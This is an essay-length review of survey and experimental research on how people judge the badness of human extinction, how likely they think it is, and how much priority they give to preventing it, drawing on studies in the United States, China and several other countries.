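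Two people who both think the lost future is twice as bad as everyone's death (F = 2D) will give opposite answers if one puts q at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. Their answers differ only because they disagree about what would happen to the survivors.

At the bottom of the table, even a person who cares far more about humanity's future than about the deaths must choose the first difference. Four existential-risk reducers chose the first difference, and this could be why some of them did.

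The measures listed in the 2019 article don't include a question about how likely participants thought recovery was. The researchers lowered the death toll to 80% to make recovery plausible, which would leave 1.6 billion survivors, roughly as many people as lived in 1900. But the control text gives only the percentage and doesn't mention recovery. Schubert began his 2018 talk by saying that experts worry civilization wouldn't recover from a collapse caused by, for example, a nuclear war. If experts worry about this, some participants probably do too, and he later listed doubts about recovery among the possible reasons why people give little weight to the lost future.

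The salience text says that recovery is possible, and the utopia text says that it happens, so either could lower a participant's q. A participant with F = 2D who put q at 0.4 after reading the control text would choose the first difference. If the salience text persuaded her that q was only 0.25, she would choose the second, because (1 − 0.5) × 2D = D, which is more than 0.6D. She would have changed her mind about the survivors' prospects while caring and thinking about the future as much as before. Some of the rise that Schubert and colleagues attribute to neglect of the future could have happened this way, and we can't tell from their data how much.

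The sterilization and animals conditions may have the same problem, although their texts don't mention recovery either. A catastrophe that leaves 80% of people sterile kills nobody, so farms, hospitals and power stations keep their staff, and the fertile 20% go on having children. If 80% of zebras die, people can protect and breed the rest. In both cases recovery seems easier than it would be for humans if 80% of them suddenly died. All four altered texts could therefore have lowered q in addition to having the effect the researchers intended.

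Researchers could separate the two effects by adding two versions. In one, they would tell participants that the survivors certainly rebuild, without asking them to consider the long term. In the other, they would ask participants to consider the long-term consequences, without saying whether recovery is possible. If the first version raised the share as much as the full reminder did, beliefs about recovery would be the more likely explanation.

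This test would be imperfect, because telling people that humanity recovers also makes them think about its future. It would help to ask every participant, after the main question, how likely they think recovery is. Their answers could refute the model's prediction that nearly everyone who puts the chance of recovery at 50% or less will choose the first difference, however much they care about the future.

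### How people respond to large numbers of deaths

There is a good deal of evidence that people don't feel harm as growing in proportion to deaths, although it is convenient to assume that it does. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) use the term "psychophysical numbing" for a declining sensitivity to each additional life as the number at risk grows. They compare it to brightness, where a light four times as intense may look only twice as bright.

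In one study, 54 students judged two aid programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students preferred the programme in the smaller camp. When the researchers asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% named the smaller camp, 14% named the larger one, and about 42% had no preference.

A power curve can describe this kind of response by setting the harm of killing a share s of the population at s^b × D, with an exponent b below 1. If b is 0.5, harm grows with the square root of the share killed. Killing 80% then does about 0.89D of harm, and killing the remaining 20% adds 0.11D. F has to exceed about 0.79D instead of 0.6D, or 1.58D if there is also a one-in-four chance that the survivors never recover.

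Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani in which people's sense of the death tolls of wars followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32. They say that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as great, but that fits an exponent of 0.5 better; with 0.32, it would seem only twice as great. The discrepancy matters little here, because an exponent of 0.32 raises the requirement to 0.86D and no exponent between zero and one can raise it above D, whereas doubts about recovery can raise it without limit. So numbing to present deaths could explain the answer of someone who thinks the lost future is nearly as bad as everyone's death, but not the answer of someone who thinks it is several times worse.

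Numbing might also make the number of future lives feel smaller. Suppose one curve with an exponent of 0.32 applies to all lost lives, present and future. If recovery were certain, the second difference would be greater only if extinction prevented more than about 48 billion future lives, ten times the 4.8 billion needed when every life counts equally. That is still a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure of 10^16. Someone who had his figure in mind and expected the survivors to recover would side with Parfit even if she were very numb to large numbers.

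Whether people are numb in this way seems to depend on how researchers ask. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies with a total of 4,799 participants. Both repeats of one study found numbing again. In all three repeats of the other, the one with the paired aid programmes, people instead preferred to save lives when those lives were a smaller proportion of those at risk. If people respond to extinction in that way, the exponent is above 1 and the requirement falls. With an exponent of 2, for example, F has to exceed only 0.28D.

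There is also a respectable argument for a curve that gets steeper. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, describe two patterns that they think moral principles could justify. In one, every life counts the same, while in the other this holds only until the losses threaten the group's survival, after which each further life matters more. A person who follows the second pattern might judge extinction uniquely bad because she cares about the group surviving, without counting any future lives. The three-outcome question can't distinguish her from a utilitarian who does count them.

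Measuring harm by the share of people killed also has some support. Mata and Vaz (2026), in *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, asked 200 online participants to compare ten deaths in a small village with ten deaths in a village four or eight times as large. About 70% leaned towards judging the deaths in the small village as worse. But percentages may affect people differently from counts. Dickert and colleagues note that people can easily tell that 80% is a large proportion, but find it hard to judge 80 lives without a comparison. In the experiment on wars, stating the same casualties as deaths per day raised the exponent to 0.99, which removed nearly all the numbing. None of the 2019 versions gives the death toll in billions, so it would be worth testing whether doing so changes the answer.

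### What one answer leaves out

Participants had to say which difference was greater, but they were not asked how much greater it was or how sure they were. Someone who thought the differences were about equal still had to choose one, and a small change in wording might have changed that choice. A 27-point rise could mean that many people changed their views slightly or that fewer people changed them a lot.

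Researchers could learn much more by varying the share of people killed in the near-extinction catastrophe. If 50% die and the survivors are sure to recover, both differences involve the same number of deaths, so anyone who gives the future any positive weight should choose the second difference. As the share rises, people who give the future less weight should switch to the first difference. Under the proportional model, someone who switches when the share passes 75% has an F of 0.5D.

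This method can't measure an F larger than D, because people with that view would never switch. Researchers could instead ask them how many times more likely than extinction a near-extinction catastrophe would have to be for preventing it to matter as much. The answers would also depend on beliefs about recovery, so researchers using either method would have to state what happens to the survivors.

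The filter on the expected ranking can also bias comparisons between conditions. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants ranked the outcomes after reading the altered texts. If a text affects who passes the filter, the people left in each condition may no longer be comparable.

This seems to have happened with the Oxford students, and there are signs of it among the British public too. Of the 248 people who read the reminder, 55 gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 33 of the 248 who read about utopia. A gap that large would arise by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time. One explanation is that a reminder to think about the long term makes pessimists think about a future they expect to be terrible, while the utopia text rules out such a future. In the model, a person whose F is below −0.2D will rank extinction as better than near-extinction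 if she thinks the survivors would recover, so she never reaches the main question.

Counting everyone who did the ranking avoids the problem, because it compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. The reminder then raised the share by 20 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States, instead of 27 and 21. The utopia text raised it by 47 and 44 points, instead of 53 and 48. These effects are smaller but still far too large to be due to chance, so the filter inflates the experimental results but doesn't fully account for them.

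### Cues about the desired answer

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, because the salience text includes the request to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, and those last three words are in bold. The Unjournal raised the possibility of "agreeability bias" in the utopia condition, meaning that people tend to go along with whatever a text seems to recommend.

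Hints in the texts can't explain all of the results. The animals and sterilization texts contain no recommendation, yet the share of British participants choosing the second difference rose by 21 and 23 points after them, nearly as much as the 27 points after the reminder. Each participant saw only one version, so participants couldn't work out the researchers' hypothesis by comparing versions. About half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read the reminder still chose the first difference, so many people were willing to resist the hint if they noticed it.

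A reminder in the same tone about the deaths and suffering would be a useful check. If it lowered the share by roughly as much as the existing reminder raised it, that would suggest people were following instructions, though the share starts at about a fifth and so doesn't have much room to fall. Giving people a longer case for the future wouldn't help with this problem, because it would add hints that they should change their minds as well as reasons to do so. Schubert recalled that someone else had run informal studies with more information and explicit ethical arguments, which seemed to have a fairly strong effect.

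How serious a problem the one-sided text is depends on what the research is for. The Unjournal asked whether the aim was to learn what people want so that governments can act on it, or to learn what would persuade people to support work to prevent extinction. A one-sided text is reasonable for studying persuasion, but for learning what people want, it would be better to give them arguments on both sides and time to think about them.

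### Judgments of badness and choices about prevention

The three-outcome question asks about badness, not priorities. Everyone who reached the main question had ranked extinction as worse than near-extinction. If they had to prevent one of the two, and both were equally likely and would cost the same to prevent, they should all choose extinction, including the large majority who found the first difference greater. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the usual answer could partly explain why societies invest relatively little in preventing extinction, but this connection looks rather weak under the model.

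The answers matter more when the likelihoods differ. The woman with an F of 0.5D would rather prevent near-extinction if it were more than about 1.9 times as likely as extinction. Someone who fully held Bostrom's view would still prefer to prevent extinction even if near-extinction were a million times as likely. The second difference alone measures the value of something more unusual, such as shelters that let 20% of people survive a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone.

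Schubert and colleagues wrote three questions about choices, but the article describes them only for the 71 people who put existential risk first. In scenario A, a catastrophe kills 50% of the world's population, after which humanity recovers to its original size and lives on for a very long time. Scenario B is painless extinction. Participants used seven-point scales to say which scenario they would want to prevent, whether they would support a political party working against A or one working against B, and which risk government leaders should morally choose to reduce. The article gives the questions' wording but not the answers.

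These questions improve on the main task in two ways. They specify that humanity recovers, which removes the doubt about q, and their scales let people express weak preferences. But they ask people to compare two whole outcomes instead of two differences. Preventing A avoids 0.5D of harm. Preventing B avoids F plus the harm of any deaths. Even a painless death may be a great harm to the person who dies. If a painless death is at least half as bad as a death in scenario A, anyone who gives the future even a little weight should choose to prevent B. A strong preference for preventing extinction on these scales therefore wouldn't show that someone finds extinction uniquely bad in the sense of the main task.

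Other research on saving lives also suggests that people's stated preferences can differ from their choices. In a small study by Dickert and colleagues, 22 students said that saving 4,500 lives was equally good in either of two refugee camps. But they had earlier tended to rate the programme in the smaller camp higher when each programme was paired with an unrelated one. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), so it is only weak evidence.

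Choices can be misleading too, because people may hold a value and still act on it badly. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) reports experiments in which 2,072 participants divided resources among several existential risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If those chances are 50% and 90%, raising the lower one by ten points lifts the overall chance from 45% to 54%, while raising the higher one by ten points lifts it only to 50%. Participants responded sensibly to how much an investment would reduce each risk, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was less likely to survive. Rephrasing the problem to emphasize survival did not change this. Participants may have cared a great deal about preventing extinction but had trouble with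 the multiplication.

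## Surveys of how bad people think extinction is, in the United States, China and elsewhere

Schubert and colleagues checked whether people think extinction is bad at all before asking anyone to compare catastrophes. Someone who expects the future to be miserable, or who thinks the planet would be better off without humans, might not mind extinction.

### The 2019 survey of Americans

The researchers recruited 210 Americans, dropped 27 who didn't finish or failed an attention check, and asked the remaining 183 whether human extinction would be bad or not bad. Of these, 143 (78%) said it would be bad. On a seven-point scale from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad", the average answer was 5.61. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.11. With an average of 5.61, a spread that large means some people must have chosen 1 or 2.

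Participants also felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 out of 7) and that they have a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69). They judged extinction worse the better they expected the future to be (r = 0.51). The researchers also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4. People who agreed more also tended to find extinction worse, but this link was much weaker (r = 0.22). Going by the squared correlations, the expected quality of the future accounts for 26% of the variation in how bad people found extinction, and the value of a new happy person accounts for only 5%.

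On the total view, the two beliefs should combine to make extinction seem worse, because it would prevent all the happy lives that a wonderful future would contain. If most participants had reasoned this way, the question about a happy person should have predicted their judgments better than it did. Perhaps people want humanity's future to go well without thinking that each additional life improves the world. Careless or confused answers to a single abstract question may also have weakened the correlation. Researchers could investigate by testing whether people's hopes for the future more strongly predict how bad they judge extinction to be if they think new happy people make the world better.

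### Why later surveys found a smaller majority

Coleman and colleagues asked two American samples and one Chinese sample a similar question, but let people answer "neither good nor bad". The table compares their results with those of the 2019 survey.

| Sample | People | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 paper | 183 | 78.1% | not offered | not offered |
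| United States, July 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

In the two later American samples together, 67% called extinction bad, 11 percentage points fewer than in 2019. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The neutral answer is a more likely explanation for the drop than Americans coming to mind extinction less.

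People choose a neutral answer when they think extinction would be neither good nor bad, but also when they're unsure, have mixed feelings or would rather not think about the question. The earlier survey had no neutral option, so all of these people had to say which way they leaned. Those who thought extinction would be neither good nor bad should have chosen "not bad", but some of the others may have chosen "bad". The later American figures would match the 78% if about two in five of the neutral respondents had leaned towards "bad".

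The 2024 survey provides some direct evidence that many of them would have. Right after the good-or-bad question, participants rated how bad extinction would be from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). Although only 66.1% had just called extinction bad, 73.7% rated it above the midpoint, so at least 19 of the 251 participants did not call it bad but then gave it a rating in the upper half of the scale. The second question may have encouraged this a little, because asking how bad something would be suggests that it would be bad.

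The average on this scale was 5.56, almost the same as the 5.61 in 2019. But the 2019 scale ended at "definitely bad", so it measured how sure people were that extinction would be bad rather than how bad they thought it would be. Someone certain that extinction would be slightly bad could choose 7 on the 2019 scale and 2 on this one.

The neutral answer may not explain the whole gap. The later surveys specified extinction within the next 100 years, and several years had passed. Offering the neutral answer to a random half of participants would show how much difference it makes.

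Some people who answered "neither good nor bad", though, probably held that as a considered view. Coleman and colleagues point out that, on some ethical theories, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. A person who accepts such a theory and imagines a painless extinction has a principled reason to be neutral. Only 42 people across all three samples called extinction good, which is too few to say much about them.

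### The reasons people endorse

In the 2022 American survey, participants rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad, from 1 (very weakest) to 7 (very strongest). Among the reasons it would be bad, they gave the highest ratings to lost progress, a duty to future generations and the pain of the dying. The pain is an immediate harm, while lost progress counts towards the second difference, at least for anyone who expects the survivors of a near-extinction catastrophe to rebuild.

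The duty to future generations is harder to classify, because extinction would leave no future generations to protect. Some respondents may have been thinking of children who are already alive, in which case the duty concerns immediate harm. Others may feel obliged to hand on what earlier generations built, which survivors of a catastrophe could still do but nobody could do after extinction. Still others may think people have a duty to make sure that future generations exist. Any of these views could lead someone to rate this reason a 7, so its popularity doesn't show that people count unlived lives as a loss.

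### What the Chinese answers can show

In China, 69.9% of respondents called extinction bad, close to the 68.6% in the American survey of 2022. The Chinese result is useful because almost everything else known about these judgments comes from Britain and the United States, but it is based on only 143 people.

Coleman and colleagues recruited 202 people in China through Lucid, an online survey panel, and gave them a professional Mandarin translation of the survey that a native speaker had reviewed. They excluded 59 (29%) for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of the 198 Americans (7%). The remaining Chinese participants were 35 years old on average, and 38% were women. They may be better educated or more used to surveys than those who failed the check, and people who join an online panel differ from those who don't.

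Even if we ignore all that, sampling error alone could mask a real difference. The true figure for people like those surveyed could be from about 62% to 77%, so the Chinese share could be roughly nine points below the American one or eleven points above it.

Coleman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in collectivist societies tend to be more optimistic about the quality of the future, and in the 2019 survey, people who expected a better future judged extinction worse. If both patterns hold in China, people there should judge extinction worse than people in the United States do. The similar percentages don't rule this out, because they measure only how many people think extinction is bad at all. Only participants in the United States rated how bad it would be.

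The same limitation matters even more for Parfit's question, which nobody asked the Chinese participants. People who call extinction bad can answer it either way, so the share of Chinese people who find extinction uniquely bad could be well below or well above a fifth. Finding out would take little more than a good translation of the three-outcome question and a larger sample. The researchers also gave only the Americans the list of reasons, so the Chinese participants' answers don't show whether they were thinking mainly of deaths or of lost progress.

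### Duties to future people in other countries

Other researchers have surveyed more countries, but they asked about duties to future people rather than how bad extinction would be. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Canon Institute for Global Studies, a Japanese research institute, reports an online survey of 3,619 people in seven countries. Between November 2024 and January 2025, participants judged twelve principles about what people today owe future generations, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant "cannot decide" and 5 meant "appropriate".

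One of these principles, "Survival of the World", is that people today need to ensure that humanity and civilization do not cease to exist because of their actions. The table compares its average score in each country with that country's average for all twelve principles.

| Country | Survival principle | All twelve principles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.77 | +0.14 |
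| France | 5.01 | 4.79 | +0.22 |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.35 | +0.25 |
| China | 5.21 | 4.99 | +0.22 |
| India | 5.13 | 5.19 | −0.06 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.25 | 5.28 | −0.03 |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.24 | +0.03 |

People in all seven countries accept the principle. The raw differences between countries probably reflect how readily people agree with appealing statements more than how they feel about extinction. South Africans gave humanity's survival the highest scores and the Japanese gave it the lowest (first column), but South Africans gave high scores to nearly everything, and the Japanese gave low ones. Survival scored higher relative to the other principles in Japan than in any other country.

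Of the twelve principles, this one varied least from country to country. China again looks much like the United States. After adjusting for age, education, urban residence and other characteristics, Hiromitsu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two countries in support for the group of principles that includes survival. However, 92% of their Chinese participants lived in cities, 85% had a college degree, and only two of the 498 were 65 or older, so we can't infer much about older or rural people in China.

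Another principle was that people today should maximize the total well-being of present and future people, which is close to the total view. It scored below the survival principle in every country except India. The gap was largest in Japan, at 0.41 points, followed by France and China, at 0.35 points each. These gaps are small, but they fit the weak correlation in the 2019 survey between finding extinction bad and thinking that a new happy person improves the world. Many people seem to want humanity to continue without being especially drawn to maximizing total happiness.

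The survival principle is too broad to test Parfit's prediction, because it covers civilization as well as humanity. A war that killed 80% of people might destroy civilization but leave more than a billion survivors, so someone could endorse the principle because near-extinction horrifies them. The principle also covers only catastrophes that people cause, so a participant could accept it and still feel no duty to stop an asteroid.

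Most people who think a duty such as ensuring survival or not harming future people is appropriate apparently don't find it a persuasive reason for a particular ban. Hiromitsu and colleagues asked participants to imagine that an advanced technology, such as artificial intelligence or nuclear technology, would benefit people now but harm future people, and that the government proposed to ban its development. Participants then picked every principle they would find persuasive as a justification for the ban. Only 33% picked survival, and 36% picked the duty to avoid harming future people. The result may understate how much people care about survival, since the scenario mentioned harm to future people and not the end of humanity.

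In *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 2,938 people about legal protection for future generations. The participants came from ten countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They widely supported giving future people more protection than the law gives them now. They also favoured granting at least some future people legal personhood and standing (the right to have a court hear one's case). In some lawmaking scenarios, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today.

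This support for future people is quite strong and extends to Latin America and East Asia, but it is only indirect evidence of how bad people think extinction is. It concerns how to treat people who will exist, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Someone with a person-affecting view could favour all these legal protections, because poisoning a river harms whoever later drinks from it, and still deny that a future without people wrongs anyone.

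### What people picture when they imagine the end

Answers about extinction also depend on what people imagine happening. When Coleman and colleagues asked about this, participants were roughly evenly split between sudden and gradual extinction, but most pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering.

That picture doesn't fit every way humanity could end. If people gradually stopped having children, for example, nobody would need to die early. If a survey described a peaceful decline, a smaller share of people might well call extinction bad, though probably still a majority, since participants tended to think even a painless extinction was bad. Coleman and colleagues recommend that future studies compare questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

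Religious belief can affect people's views much more. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive …*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) report that one-third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. After six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious.

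Petrova (2026) describes their questionnaire in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Its five parts covered how soon participants expected the end of the world, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural power would, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would ultimately be good or bad. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause, and they tended to see the end more positively, as a step towards a better state. Nonreligious participants did not see it positively and felt it was further away.

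Some of these people are clearly not thinking of extinction. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who expect to play a part in the apocalypse and believe a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. The world they imagine still has a future, possibly a very good one, as in the utopia condition with the catastrophe included, except that the good future comes because of the catastrophe instead of in spite of it.

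People use "the end of the world" to mean different events, so a survey that asked whether it would be bad would mix judgments about all of them. In their 2024 survey, Coleman and colleagues reduced this problem by defining extinction to mean that no human being will ever live again. Even so, people whose religion rules out extinction may struggle to set aside what they expect to happen and judge it. Some of those who called extinction good may have done so for this reason, or because they think humans do more harm than good.

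Beliefs about the end also correlated with attitudes to prevention. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, each participant considered one type of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk. Petrova reports that people who expected humans to cause the end saw the risk as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem. People who saw the end as good tolerated more risk but also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers. These correlations don't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

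The religious participants were all Christian, Jewish or Muslim. Petrova notes that people may picture the end differently in societies that see time as cyclical or where belief in reincarnation is widespread. Someone who expects the world to begin again may not see the death of every human as the loss of the whole future, and researchers would need to know that before interpreting their answer to the three-outcome question.

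## How much priority people give to preventing extinction

A person can think extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still want her government to spend its next billion on hospitals, perhaps because she thinks extinction is very unlikely or that the money would do little to prevent it.

Expected value is the standard way of combining how good an outcome is with how likely it is. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman and colleagues compare saving one life for certain with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 lives, so it is far better by this standard. They use expected value as a benchmark for the public's answers, without claiming that people think this way, and they mention rival theories that allow for more caution about risk.

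The same calculation applies to extinction. Suppose the risk is 5% and society's best efforts would lower it to 4.9%. With eight billion people alive, the expected gain is eight million lives, not counting future people. If those efforts would lower the risk to 1%, the gain is 320 million. So people who agree about how bad and how likely extinction is can reasonably disagree about how much priority preventing it deserves.

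### How likely people think extinction is

In the 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 5%. In 2023, the median Chinese participant put the chance this century at 15%. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks. The difference between the countries was not significant (P = 0.10), and the averages were much closer than the medians, at 20.1% in the United States and 22.5% in China. About three-quarters of participants in each country put the chance at 1% or more.

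These estimates look similar to those of specialists. A 2022 forecasting tournament included experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

The organisers also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median answer was 5%. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described a follow-up in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities for comparison, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000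 times lower.

A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530. Anyone who believed the lower estimate and counted only people now alive would have a strong reason to put healthcare first. Coleman and colleagues say that very low estimates, such as below 1 in 10,000, could have explained why people don't put preventing extinction first, but that people's actual estimates are much higher. The tournament's follow-up makes this much less certain.

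It's hard to say which figure is closer to what people believe. People probably overstate small risks when they type percentages. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a write-up of a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, also reports a median of 5% for the next 100 years. A fifth of those participants entered zero, but only 4% entered anything between zero and 1%, so people who think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may enter 1% instead of a smaller number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" for chances below 1%, because percentages would need decimals.

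The list of tiny probabilities may have distorted answers in the other direction. Karger said that when the organisers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Coleman and colleagues warn that estimates could depend heavily on wording and that many people struggle with probabilities.

### How likely it would have to be

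Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, again without a significant difference (P = 0.41). Most participants (71.4% of the Americans and 64.3% of the Chinese) gave an answer higher than their own estimate of the likelihood, so by their own standards extinction isn't likely enough for preventing it to be the highest priority.

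Comparing each person's two answers avoids some of the problems with interpreting percentages. Someone may write 5% to mean "very unlikely" and 30% to mean "a real possibility", and which answer is higher is informative even if the exact numbers aren't.

Taken literally, a required likelihood of 30% means that a person would put something else ahead of preventing extinction even if the chance of everyone dying were 29%. Coleman and colleagues call the figures remarkably high and say it is unclear why people give them. Some participants may have taken "the very highest priority" to mean a wartime emergency in which schools and hospitals have to wait. The question also omits how much society could reduce the risk, which participants would need to know to work out an answer from expected value.

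### One issue alone and one issue among eight

When the same American participants were asked only about reducing the risks of extinction, 62.7% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

This is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Of the 185 participants, 116 agreed that preventing extinction should be the highest priority, but 132 estimated the likelihood of extinction to be below the level they said would justify that priority. Those two numbers add up to 63 more than 185, so at least 63 people, about a third of the sample, did both.

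The most natural explanation is that the statement mentions one grave problem and no competing use of the money, so a participant could agree with it and also with the same statement about poverty. A commenter on *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* made this point, suspecting that people want far more things "prioritized" than is realistically possible. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 2018 participants gave median ratings of 2.5 for how much the government prioritizes preventing extinction and 6.2 for how much it should, but they might have wanted a similar increase for education.

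The answers about spending need the same caution. The median American in the 2022 survey thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. World income was roughly $100 trillion that year, so 11% would be about $11 trillion. Coleman and colleagues did not ask what people would give up to pay for this, so although the answers are good evidence that people want more spending, they don't reliably show how much more.

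In 2024, the researchers asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), which did require them to choose between issues.

| Issue | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
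| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

When people ranked issues by priority, preventing extinction came sixth on average. Only one issue can come first in a ranking, so a person who had agreed that preventing extinction should be the highest priority would have to put it above healthcare.

People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, though. Its standard deviation of 2.73 is the largest in the table, and larger than the 2.3 that would result if everyone had ranked it at random. Many people must therefore have put it at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom. Its sixth place overall averages these opposing views and may match those of rather few people.

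Different people took the two surveys, nearly two years apart, so question format may not be the only reason the results differ. Researchers could test the effect of format by randomly assigning people to the statement or the ranking, and by asking some of them to agree or disagree with the same statement reworded to be about healthcare.

Just mentioning other uses of government money doesn't seem to be enough to make people give preventing extinction a low priority. In their 2019 survey, Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether funding work to reduce extinction risk was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, which favours the work on extinction risk. But these participants were answering a series of questions about how bad extinction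 would be and whether they had a duty to prevent it, and they didn't have to rank the areas individually.

### Asking first about a city

People may decide how much priority to give to preventing extinction by comparing how likely they think extinction is with how likely it would have to be to deserve priority. If so, lowering the likelihood they require should lead them to give it more priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans in January 2023.

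Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world. The researchers expected the contrast to make the scale of extinction more obvious. They adapted this method, called unit asking, from research on charitable giving.

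The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who counts only deaths and would put the city first at a 40% risk should put extinction first at a risk of 0.005%. The median required likelihood was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among participants who had considered the city, a much smaller drop than counting only deaths would imply.

All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and each of five current issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.25).

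Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not primarily base their priorities on these two likelihoods, but their experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. The required likelihood exceeded the estimate for 75.1% of the control group and 62.7% of those who had considered the city, so the city question changed this for only about one person in eight. If each of those people had raised their priority rating by a full point, the average would have risen by 0.12, and it actually rose by 0.10. One might expect an effect of that size if the likelihoods did matter, and the study was too small to distinguish it from zero.

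The lower required likelihoods may also partly reflect a wish to appear consistent. A participant who has just written 10% for a city can see that writing 20% for the whole world would look silly, so she may write 5% without feeling any differently about extinction.

### Training in expected value

The second experiment, in March 2023, tested whether people fail to put extinction first because nobody has taught them to multiply probabilities by stakes. Of the 568 Americans in the final sample, some took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and the rest took none. The trainees learned to estimate an event's probability and the harm it would do, then multiply the two. In one example, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but could kill thousands of people, which was enough harm to justify preparing for it. The trainees also did three practice problems, and 85.4% got at least two right.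 The researchers then told them to use expected value for the remaining questions.

| Measure | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimated likelihood of extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The trained group gave preventing extinction practically the same priority as the other group did. The two groups also hardly differed in how likely they thought extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority (P = 0.46), but the trained group thought extinction was much less likely. More of the trained group therefore thought extinction wasn't likely enough to be the top priority, which is the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

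The paper does not explain why the estimates fell. Practising on examples such as the volcano may have reminded people how small a probability can be, much as the lightning example did in the tournament's follow-up. The fall also makes the result for priorities harder to interpret, because if the training made people take the stakes more seriously but think extinction less likely, the two effects could have cancelled out.

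Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction. This is quite plausible, because the volcano example involves a limited number of deaths, whereas judging extinction also requires people to decide whether to count the lost future and how much it is worth, which they can't learn from training in multiplication. They also suggest that participants may already have been approximating expected value, in which case there was little to teach them.

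### Why priorities might stay the same

Coleman and colleagues emphasize the explanation that people's priorities are relatively fixed. In the abstract of the accepted version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, they call these judgments "hard to change by reason-based interventions". The 2018 survey reported in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* fits this to some extent. People who thought extinction within 100 years was more likely tended to want the government to give it more priority, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

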